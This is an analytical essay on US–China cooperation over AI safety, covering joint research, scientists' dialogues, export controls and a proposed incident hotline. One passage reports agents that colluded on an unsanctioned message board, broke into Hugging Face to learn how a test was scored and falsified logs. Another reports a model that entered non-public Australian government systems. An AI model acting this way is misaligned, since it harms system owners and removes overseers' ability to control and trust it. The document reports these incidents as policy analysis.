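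Vaynman and Volpe do not discuss Open Skies, but the treaty fits their theory's expectations for aircraft, tanks and artillery. These weapons are easy to recognise, so a photograph is often enough, and states protect their other secrets by limiting what inspectors can see. The theory explains the treaty's design better than its end. Tanks were as easy to recognise in 2020 as in 2002, but the relationship between the two governments had changed. This does not contradict the theory, because Vaynman and Volpe try only to separate the effect of technology from that of politics.

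Chemical weapons are harder for them to explain. They give chemical and biological technology the same ratings, with few military uses, many civilian ones, and little to tell the two apart. Yet they count chemical weapons among the technologies that states can inspect, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has intrusive inspections. Something other than the ratings must explain why the biological weapons ban has none. Chemical companies also worried about trade secrets, but they pressed for limits on the inspections, and governments found a compromise. Industry and governments might have reached a compromise on biological inspections too.

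### The prediction for AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to fail. Military and civilian AI systems may look the same from outside, so an inspector would need access to their inner workings. Because AI is spreading through armies and economies, that access could expose many other secrets. They suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they build, because others can observe the effects of an action. However, a state can then respond only after the damage is done.

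This prediction goes beyond their evidence. Their 24 technologies are all weapons or vehicles that carry weapons. They deliberately left out technologies that only improve other weapons, and they describe AI as one of these. They say that most of the excluded technologies would fall in the dead zone and that no agreements limit them, which seems to support the prediction. But they also concede that states had little to gain from limiting those technologies. If AI could cause a disaster that hurts both sides, states would have more to gain from limiting it than they had with electricity or microprocessors.

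A technology can also move into or out of the dead zone. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for satellites and missiles, and the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze. By the early 1970s, most missiles were in silos and looked quite different from space rockets. Satellites moved into the dead zone as civilian spacecraft became able to approach and damage other spacecraft. AI could become easier to inspect if, for example, armies trained and ran their systems in separate data centres, but companies and armies increasingly use the same models.

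States could also write a rule that makes the distinction unnecessary. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests also applied to civil explosions, so nobody had to prove what an explosion was for. A limit on the size of any AI training run, or a duty to test every powerful model, would work the same way. Inspectors would not have to tell uses apart, but they would still have to check compliance without learning how the model works. Bucknall and colleagues consider methods for such checks one of the most suitable subjects for rivals to research together.

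## What American and Chinese AI researchers do together

Researchers in the United States and China have worked together on AI for decades, even though their governments may find it hard to inspect each other's AI. They write papers together, build on each other's published models and meet to discuss AI's dangers. Most of this requires no agreement between the two governments, but both have recently made it harder.

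### Joint papers

WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* (2026) found that 141 of the 5,290 papers (2.7%) at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. Researchers are classified by institution, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as American. A paper by a team of twenty with one member in Beijing counts as much as one by an equal partnership.

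*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) looks at pairs of authors instead:

international collaboration = m / (n(n − 1)/2)

A paper's score is the share of its author pairs whose members are from different countries. A paper with two American and two Chinese authors has six pairs, four of them international, so it scores 0.67. A paper by a team of ten with one foreign member scores 0.2. Across 13 leading AI conferences, the United States and China accounted for about 12.4% of international collaboration, which declined between 2020 and 2024. The 12.4% share is compatible with WIRED's much smaller figure, because WIRED's total includes the many papers whose authors all work in one country.

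*How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (The National, 2025) cites Georgetown University data showing that American and Chinese researchers published more than 46,000 AI papers together over the previous decade, more than any other pair of countries. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million publications from 2000 to 2025 and concluded that the research world has been splitting since 2022. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), they found that the partnership peaked in 2019 and that joint papers have since made up a smaller share of the total. The number of joint papers may still not have fallen, because Chinese researchers now publish far more than they did.

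Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American authors in AI safety research, and stayed ahead. They left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so the finding does not cover the most recent years. They counted a paper once for each foreign country, so a paper with co-authors in China and Britain counted toward both totals. Most American safety papers had no foreign authors.

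A newer count covers only research on bias in AI systems. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found 29 papers by American and British authors together, 17 by Americans and Canadians, 14 by Americans and Germans, and 13 by Americans and Chinese. The 13 papers with Chinese authors were about 22% of China's 60 papers but only 3% of America's 389, while the 29 with British authors were 37% of Britain's total. China's lead as America's research partner therefore does not extend to every kind of research on AI's harms, perhaps because ideas of fairness depend so much on a country's politics.

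Many of the joint papers come from people who met when a Chinese researcher was studying in America, and such meetings may become less common. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) reports a Carnegie China study of 10,280 authors from NeurIPS 2025. Of these, 41% worked in China, up from 27% in 2022, and 34% worked in the United States, down from 46%. Among those with a first degree from China, 69% worked there, up from 57%. If fewer Chinese researchers spend their early careers in America, researchers in the two countries will have fewer friendships to build on in ten years, even if every restriction is lifted.

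### Microsoft Research Asia

The best-known joint effort in AI research between the two countries is Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, which Bill Gates set up in 1998. Microsoft wanted Chinese talent and a foothold in the Chinese market. The laboratory's first head was Kai-Fu Lee, who later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI.

In 2015, a team there led by Kaiming He solved a problem that was holding back the whole field. Neural networks process data in layers, and more layers should let them recognise more complicated patterns. But beyond a certain depth, adding layers made networks worse, even on the images they had trained on. He's team added a shortcut that carries the input of each group of layers, x, straight to its output:

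output = x + F(x)

The layers only have to learn the correction, F(x). If no correction is useful, training can push F(x) towards zero so that the input passes through unchanged, which is much easier than learning to copy it. The team could train 152 layers with these residual networks. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses the same shortcuts, so developers in both countries still depend on an idea from this laboratory.

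Microsoft published the method, so neither country gained an exclusive advantage from it. Kaiming He moved to Facebook, and his co-author Sun Jian became chief scientist of the Chinese company Megvii, which is now on an American sanctions list. The laboratory had trained people who later worked for companies in both countries, which critics of such ventures can reasonably see as help to a rival.

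The laboratory eventually came under political pressure too. The New York Times reported in January 2024 that Microsoft's leaders had debated the laboratory's future and kept it open, but restricted its work on subjects such as facial recognition and quantum computing.

### What open-weight models transfer

Researchers can also help one another without being in touch. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, run and alter the model. Many Chinese laboratories built their first language models on Llama, from the American company Meta, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. At NeurIPS 2025, Llama was a key part of 106 papers with Chinese authors, and 63 papers with American authors used Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Jeffrey Ding, who studied the sharing of nuclear locks, told WIRED that the two countries' AI ecosystems were "inextricably enmeshed"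 and that both benefited.

An open-weight model gives the recipient more than a paper does, because it works straight away. Safety researchers can examine its internal workings and test it as often as they like, which a company's online service would not allow. But the weights do not include the training data or the engineers' experience of what failed. Developers cannot withdraw a model after releasing it, and a user with some skill can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

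Chinese companies have commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that open release attracts investors and talent, and that companies short of chips struggle to serve many customers while also training new models. But Beijing has become more cautious. In July 2026, officials discussed export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open ones, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models*. By then, the Chinese model GLM 5.2 was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities, and Washington had just blocked foreign access to Mythos. By late October, China had new export controls on AI, though Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, judged in *AI Safety in China* that they would not end open-weight releases.

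### The scientists' dialogues

Since 2023, Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen unofficial discussions of AI risks. These are track II dialogues, in which private experts meet without authority to commit their governments. The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the Safe AI Forum organises. (Siddiqui, one of the two lead authors of the paper by Bucknall and colleagues, works for the Forum.)

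The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists 19 names on the meeting's statement, which called for global action on AI safety. They include Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao and Bengio have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

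In Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. A system should not, for example, copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed this statement alongside Yao. At the third meeting, in Venice that September, the scientists called AI safety a "global public good" and asked governments to prepare together for emergencies. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* described the result as the most substantive consensus so far. Yao and Hinton signed again, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on the research group FAR.AI's website.

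The fourth meeting was in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, Hinton, Yao and others discussed misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. A fifth meeting followed in London.

Participants in a separate dialogue on AI and national security published a glossary in August 2024 that gives the American and Chinese definitions of the same terms. They updated it in January 2026. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that such work survives political trouble because it is useful to each side at home.

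Two larger projects also include scientists from both countries. In April 2025, more than 100 researchers, some from American AI companies and some from Chinese universities, met in Singapore and agreed on a list of research priorities known as the Singapore Consensus. They divided the priorities into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps this structure and has sections on the risk of losing control of AI and on secure facilities for testing it. Agreeing on a list is coordination, since each country can then do the research by itself.

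The other project, the International AI Safety Report, reviews the evidence on what AI can do and how to manage its risks. Bengio chairs it, and its secretariat is in the British government's AI Security Institute. According to Xu's China Daily article *Seminar discusses global challenges and the need for shared governance* (2026), more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated or supported the experts who contributed to the second edition. Yao, Zhang and Concordia AI's Kwan Yee Ng contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

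### From the dialogues to government policy

Some of the same people have since shaped Chinese institutions. In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) names Yao among the association's founders, along with the former diplomat Fu Ying and Xue Lan of Tsinghua. Yao had already signed three of the dialogues' statements. But the association is a network of people who already had jobs elsewhere, so it has less capacity than its foreign counterparts.

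Chinese policy has also moved towards the subjects the scientists raised. China's latest AI safety framework lists the risk that a model might deceive its evaluators, hide what it can do or acquire resources without permission. Zhou Bowen, who chairs the official working group on AI safety standards, has proposed that countries recognise each other's test results, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

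None of this proves that the dialogues changed policy. Chinese officials read the same research as everyone else, and the AI incidents of 2026 gave them their own reasons to worry. Yao was already an eminent government adviser before the first meeting, so the dialogues may have reflected his influence more than they created it. There is even less evidence that the dialogues influenced Washington. Nobody has shown that the scientists brought about the official September 2026 agreement on AI incidents. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, by contrast, could take the seismologists' plan directly to Gorbachev.

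Governments and experts also still have different priorities. In more than 1,500 written submissions ahead of a 2026 United Nations dialogue on AI, most groups put safety first, but governments ranked help for countries with less AI capacity highest, according to Brookings' *A Summer of AI Summits Reveals a Widening US-China Divide*.

### Safety research in China

Chinese researchers can contribute much more to joint safety work than they could a few years ago. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up roughly 60% from about 36 in June 2025. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI also identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) had found nearly 15 papers a month and 11 key groups. These counts don't measure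 the papers' quality. Comparing two single months can also exaggerate a trend, but timing is unlikely to explain why output has nearly quadrupled since 2024.

Companies have been slower. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* reports that Concordia AI found only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety results with any release over the previous year. Using a stricter measure, the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31, or 3.6%, of the 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. For nine of those 31, the results were available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

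The two findings are compatible because a company that publishes one result in a year meets the first standard but may not meet the second for dozens of other models. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, which also release minor models with little documentation. A company may also test a model and keep the results private. But SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had published tests of a leading text model covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, while American companies have published safety reports for some of their major models.

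Chinese developers may also lose control over what they disclose. Z.ai kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that one of its GLM models had found. It later removed the list and said it would report new findings through state databases, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*.

Funding also limits cooperation. Nick Corvino estimates in ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, while independent groups in China have almost nothing. Foreign charities can work there only through a registered office or an approved Chinese partner. Most Chinese safety research therefore takes place at universities and state-backed laboratories such as Shanghai AI Lab, which co-authors about one in ten of the papers and also builds its own AI models. An American who wants a Chinese partner for safety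 research will usually have to work with an institution linked to the state, and American security rules discourage such partnerships.

### Restrictions on both sides

Governments typically expect academics to check a foreign partner's identity, possible military links and whether they appear on sanctions lists before starting joint work. Export controls also cover some equipment and software. In December 2024, the United States and China renewed their 1979 agreement on scientific cooperation for five years but limited it to basic research, excluding AI and other sensitive technologies. The agreement covers work between government agencies, so university researchers can still write papers together.

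Fear has probably deterred more researchers than the rules have. The first Trump administration's China Initiative, which was meant to catch economic spies, mostly targeted scholars of Chinese heritage. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that colleagues worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at another university said his department now finds it very hard to get applicants from China's two leading universities.

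Even a brief restriction can quickly damage cooperation between American and Chinese researchers. On 23 March 2026, the organisers of the AI conference NeurIPS published rules that seemed to bar anyone from an institution under American sanctions, including several large Chinese companies. They reversed the ban after four days, apologised and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. But the China Association for Science and Technology had already cut funding for travel to the conference, and it still refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers when it judged scientists' work. Some Chinese researchers decided not to submit papers because they feared it would harm their careers.

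The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026, it loosened the limits to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a change that the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* calls incoherent and unenforceable. The United States then tightened controls on foreign data centres, where Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips without importing them. Since 19 November, data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed an American licence for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it completely loses access to chips in foreign data centres.

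The other big dispute is about distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer never sees the stronger model's weights. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

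Reuters (2026) reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. An American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors. No published evidence settles how much it contributed.

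China has added its own restrictions. It can stop citizens from leaving the country for months or years if they have broken export controls in ways that threaten national security. It also planned to require government approval for American investment in its leading AI companies, according to daily.dev's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms*.

### The argument over tighter limits

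Supporters of tighter limits think a larger American lead would make AI safer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, or Chinese projects that had not slowed down would overtake them. With a three-month lead, for example, American companies could spend at most three months on extra precautions. Chip controls and measures against distillation would give them more time. This argument about relative gains is strongest if China would refuse to slow down whatever the United States did.

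Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI replies in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody can say how large a lead would be enough. Qian recalls asking people in Washington and getting no clear answer. American models have stayed ahead in test after test, but people still talk as if China were about to win. If that anxiety does not depend on the size of the lead, a larger one may never persuade anyone to slow down. The objection is persuasive about politics, but it does not show that a longer lead would be useless to a government that wanted to use it.

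Opponents also say that chip limits leave Chinese companies with too little computing power for safety tests. Several people made this point to the Asia Society at a Shanghai conference in July, according to its report *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). They may be right, but Chinese companies have an obvious interest in getting more chips. The Asia Society also found that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of obeying rules, so they would probably use many of the extra chips to make models more capable.

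*China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* used data on 350,000 scientists and 5 million papers and found that joint papers had more impact. This may be partly because the best scientists attract foreign partners most easily. Higher impact also won't reassure people who think the rival country gains more from it.

A government can refuse to sell a rival its best processors and still let its scientists work with the rival's scientists on how to test a model for dangerous behaviour. But Chinese researchers who fear being shut out of a conference, or punished at home for attending it, are unlikely to distinguish between limits on chips and limits on joint research. Asia Society's contacts in China said they most wanted Washington to remove companies from its blacklists.

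Leading Chinese experts still seem willing to work with Americans. At a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, several rejected American executives' calls for a slowdown but favoured cooperation on safety, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. One of them, Gong Ke, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reporting.

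## Talks between the American and Chinese governments on AI

American and Chinese officials have met about AI far less often than the two countries' scientists have. The officials held a first round of talks in Geneva in May 2024 and a second in New York in September 2026, when the United States proposed a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. The two presidents approved the channel within days, but by early December neither government had publicly explained how it would work.

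### From Geneva to Beijing

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued separate statements afterwards and announced no agreement and no date for another meeting.

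Presidents Biden and Xi pledged in Lima on 16 November 2024 to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the pledge, but neither has explained how the other could verify compliance. Biden left office two months later, and the next round of talks took place 28 months after the Geneva round.

When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was with him, said the two countries would set up an AI safety protocol and could talk because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Beijing soon confirmed that there would be a formal dialogue. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) noted that both governments worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. But The Straits Times' *Despite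 trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that the presidents did not formalise the idea in May, so they probably agreed on the principle but not the format. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first of its kind under Trump.

### The September agreement

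A few days before the New York talks, Bessent told Axios that he wanted to discuss shared risks and expected to cover both open-weight and closed models. The same week, the Chinese Foreign Ministry rejected American executives' calls to slow AI development and warned against "spreading panic", as the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reported.

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. Beijing had accepted it by 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington.

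The two governments described the agreement in almost the same words. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and a bilateral channel for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists the same elements. The two versions differed mainly in what they called the technology, because Trump had decided that American documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term. China's Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied this and said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

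The presidents' own remarks differed more. According to the Chinese account reported by the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, Xi said that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reason to cooperate, and Trump replied that they should strengthen cooperation. Trump told reporters in Washington that America was at least a year ahead and would not slow down. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

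Bessent and Vice Premier He also lead their countries' trade negotiations, and they set up the AI dialogue under the same mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This gives the dialogue two senior leaders who already meet regularly, but it may also make the dialogue depend on the trade truce, which the presidents extended by only two months.

### The speech, the Shenzhen meeting and the missing round

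On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said they were setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary of the agreement had mentioned neither testing before release nor human authority over decisions.

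Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep people involved in every military decision made with SI and not to let it carry out major military actions by itself. The Chinese account was much more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that the Chinese Foreign Ministry did not mention any limits on military systems.

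VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the military pledge appeared in no written statement after the talks. That makes it weaker than the Lima pledge, which both governments published, though it covered far fewer decisions. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since keeping AI under human control is a standard Chinese position. But Beijing could later say it accepted only the general principle.

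The wording also leaves much undefined. A commander could be involved in the decision by confirming every strike, or by approving a whole operation and then letting software choose the targets. Neither government has said which of these would satisfy the agreement, what counts as a major action or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless the limits were clear. He also said that experts still lacked concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

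The next round of the dialogue was due by the end of November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th, but no account of a meeting seems to have appeared since. In early December, the South China Morning Post called the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel unclear and said that Bessent and Vice Premier He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Officials may have met quietly or online, but they have not published any agreement.

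### What each government wants

Bessent has said the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. The risk from non-state actors probably explains his interest in open-weight models, since anyone can download them and Chinese companies publish the most capable ones.

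The first danger became much less hypothetical in July 2026, when agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. According to the American broadcaster VOA, the agents also tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs.

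OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so the American government did not have to explain the attack to a rival. But the agents' behaviour did not depend on where the target was. In June, another OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of a health statistics service run by the government of Australia, an American ally. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records, EconoTimes reported. If a model had entered a Chinese ministry's systems in the same way, officials there could easily have taken it for an American intelligence operation.

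Chinese experts cite such incidents too. Li Yan heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at CICIR, a state think tank in Beijing. Writing on the Hong Kong site HK01, Li mentions models that break out of their test environments, forge identities and deceive people, and describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone speeds up even as calls to slow down grow louder.

Beijing mainly fears that Washington will use safety as a reason to hold China back. Li objects to governments stretching the idea of national security to cut supply chains, and The Straits Times reports that China has opposed measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. Chinese commentators expected more American controls whatever the talks produced, according to Asia Times (2026). They also thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the race, while Bessent had said the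 United States could hold them because it was winning. Each side could therefore present the talks at home as a sign of strength.

American policy gives Beijing some grounds for suspicion. On the last day of Xi's visit, four senators from both parties proposed a ban on buying certain Chinese optical components for sensitive federal systems. The American rule on chips in foreign data centres took effect on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. Washington also has reason for caution, because a detailed exchange about how to test or control advanced models could help Chinese developers.

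China would also prefer a wider forum. At a press conference on 28 September, a foreign reporter suggested that the new mechanism was closer to the narrow American approach, which focuses on safety and warnings, than to China's call for broad international rules. The Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not answer directly and repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Sputnik's Chinese service (2026).

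An incident channel avoids most of these objections. It would not slow China's AI industry or reveal how American models work, and a warning about a runaway agent helps whichever country the agent has reached. In Grieco's terms, the gap in gains between the two sides should be small.

### What an incident channel needs

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the two sides would probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose an American company is testing how well its AI agents can hack, and a mistake leaves the test network connected to the internet. One agent breaks into a Chengdu hospital's computers, and doctors lose access to patient records. The table traces the incident on an optimistic timetable.

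| Time | What should happen | Not publicly settled |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 2 | The hospital alerts the Chinese authorities, who trace the intrusion to American servers | Whom they can ask in Washington |
| Hour 5 | The company finds the agent's activity and tells the American government | Whether it has to, and how soon |
| Hour 6 | American officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to report | The threshold |
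| Hour 7 | A duty officer contacts a counterpart in Beijing | Who staffs each end |
| Hour 8 | Washington sends the details China needs to stop the agent | What to share and how to protect the rest |
| Hour 9 | Beijing replies with what it has seen | Whether it has to reply, and what happens next |

The first weak point is incident reporting within each country. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. A 2025 California law gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify. The reports also go to the state rather than the federal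 government. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 give network operators between one and four hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents. In the Chengdu case, Beijing would therefore probably hear from the victim well before Washington heard from the company, so the Chinese government would need a way to ask questions as well as receive warnings.

Experts disagree about the threshold for a warning. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. That would cover many more incidents than Chan's standard of serious harm, including some that companies fix within hours. A low threshold could bury important warnings among minor ones, but a high one would rule out early warnings, because nobody knows at the start how much damage an agent will do. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents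 during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. According to Lianhe Zaobao, Richardson, a consultant at the market research firm Counterpoint, told AFP that this distinction is the hard part because it is often impossible to tell quickly whether a state, an individual or an accident caused an incident.

Both governments in effect want to answer the same questions. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, set out Chinese aims for the November round. The two countries would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and on what should happen if one side fails to report. The last point goes beyond anything Washington has proposed in public.

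Staffing should be easier. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutions. Bessent and Vice Premier He can't be on call at night, and trade officials are not the obvious people to read an AI agent's logs. Sisson says that information about an incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons or similarly critical systems would have to reach both leaders quickly.

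The hospital would need to know which servers the agent was using, when it got in and how to shut it out. It would not need the model's weights or the results of the test. But the agent may have used a software flaw that nobody else knew about, and describing the flaw would give China a hacking tool that American agencies might have wanted to keep. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. Chan suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that give away nothing important.

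Finally, Beijing has to believe the message. Suppose it thinks at first that there is a 20% chance that the intrusion was deliberate. It expects Washington to report 90% of accidents promptly, and to claim an accident after 30% of deliberate attacks, as a cover. If the message comes, the chance of a deliberate attack falls to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 8%

If no message comes, it rises to

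(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 64%

Without a channel, silence would mean nothing and the figure would stay at 20%. A channel that both sides expect to work therefore makes silence alarming, even though it may only mean that a company has not yet told its own government. The two countries would be safer if they set up domestic reporting before relying on the channel.

According to EconoTimes, the legal scholar Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one side could misread a technical event as an attack if the two sides lack shared criteria and an agreed way to respond.

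### Earlier hotlines and naval agreements

During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. The American and Soviet governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963, and it opened that August. It connected teleprinters, not telephones, so that each side could write in its own language and give the other time to translate. Each side encrypted its messages with random tapes that it used only once, so neither had to reveal its more sensitive codes. Operators sent test messages around the clock.

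During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship, not to join the war. Washington would have to send a similar message about the agent in Chengdu. But Johnson knew where his aircraft were and what they had been ordered to do, while a government may not know where a company's agent is or what it has been told to do.

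The hotline did not oblige either government to use it. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Negotiators could write that threshold in a sentence because a nuclear detonation is easy to define. An AI agreement has no equally obvious threshold to use.

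The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with smaller dangers. American and Soviet warships had been following each other closely, pretending to attack and sometimes colliding. The two navies agreed not to aim guns or missile launchers at each other's ships, to signal before dangerous manoeuvres and to exchange information about collisions. The Soviet side had wanted minimum distances between ships, but the agreement left this to captains' judgment. Officers met every year to review recent incidents, and the meetings continued through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the tensions of the early 1980s. They probably lasted because the participants were sailors discussing seamanship with little publicity, and both sides wanted to avoid accidents.

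The United States and China have a worse record of communicating in crises. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to The Straits Times. The two militaries had signed an agreement on maritime safety the year before, but it set up meetings and contained no rules for ships or aircraft. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, killing the Chinese pilot, American officials again struggled for hours to reach their counterparts. The two militaries did not adopt rules of behaviour for encounters until 2014.

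China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed in April 2024. During the suspension, the risk of an accident near Taiwan was higher than usual, which made the talks more necessary. The Chinese government treated them as something it could withdraw to show displeasure, while the American government saw them as a safety measure for both sides.

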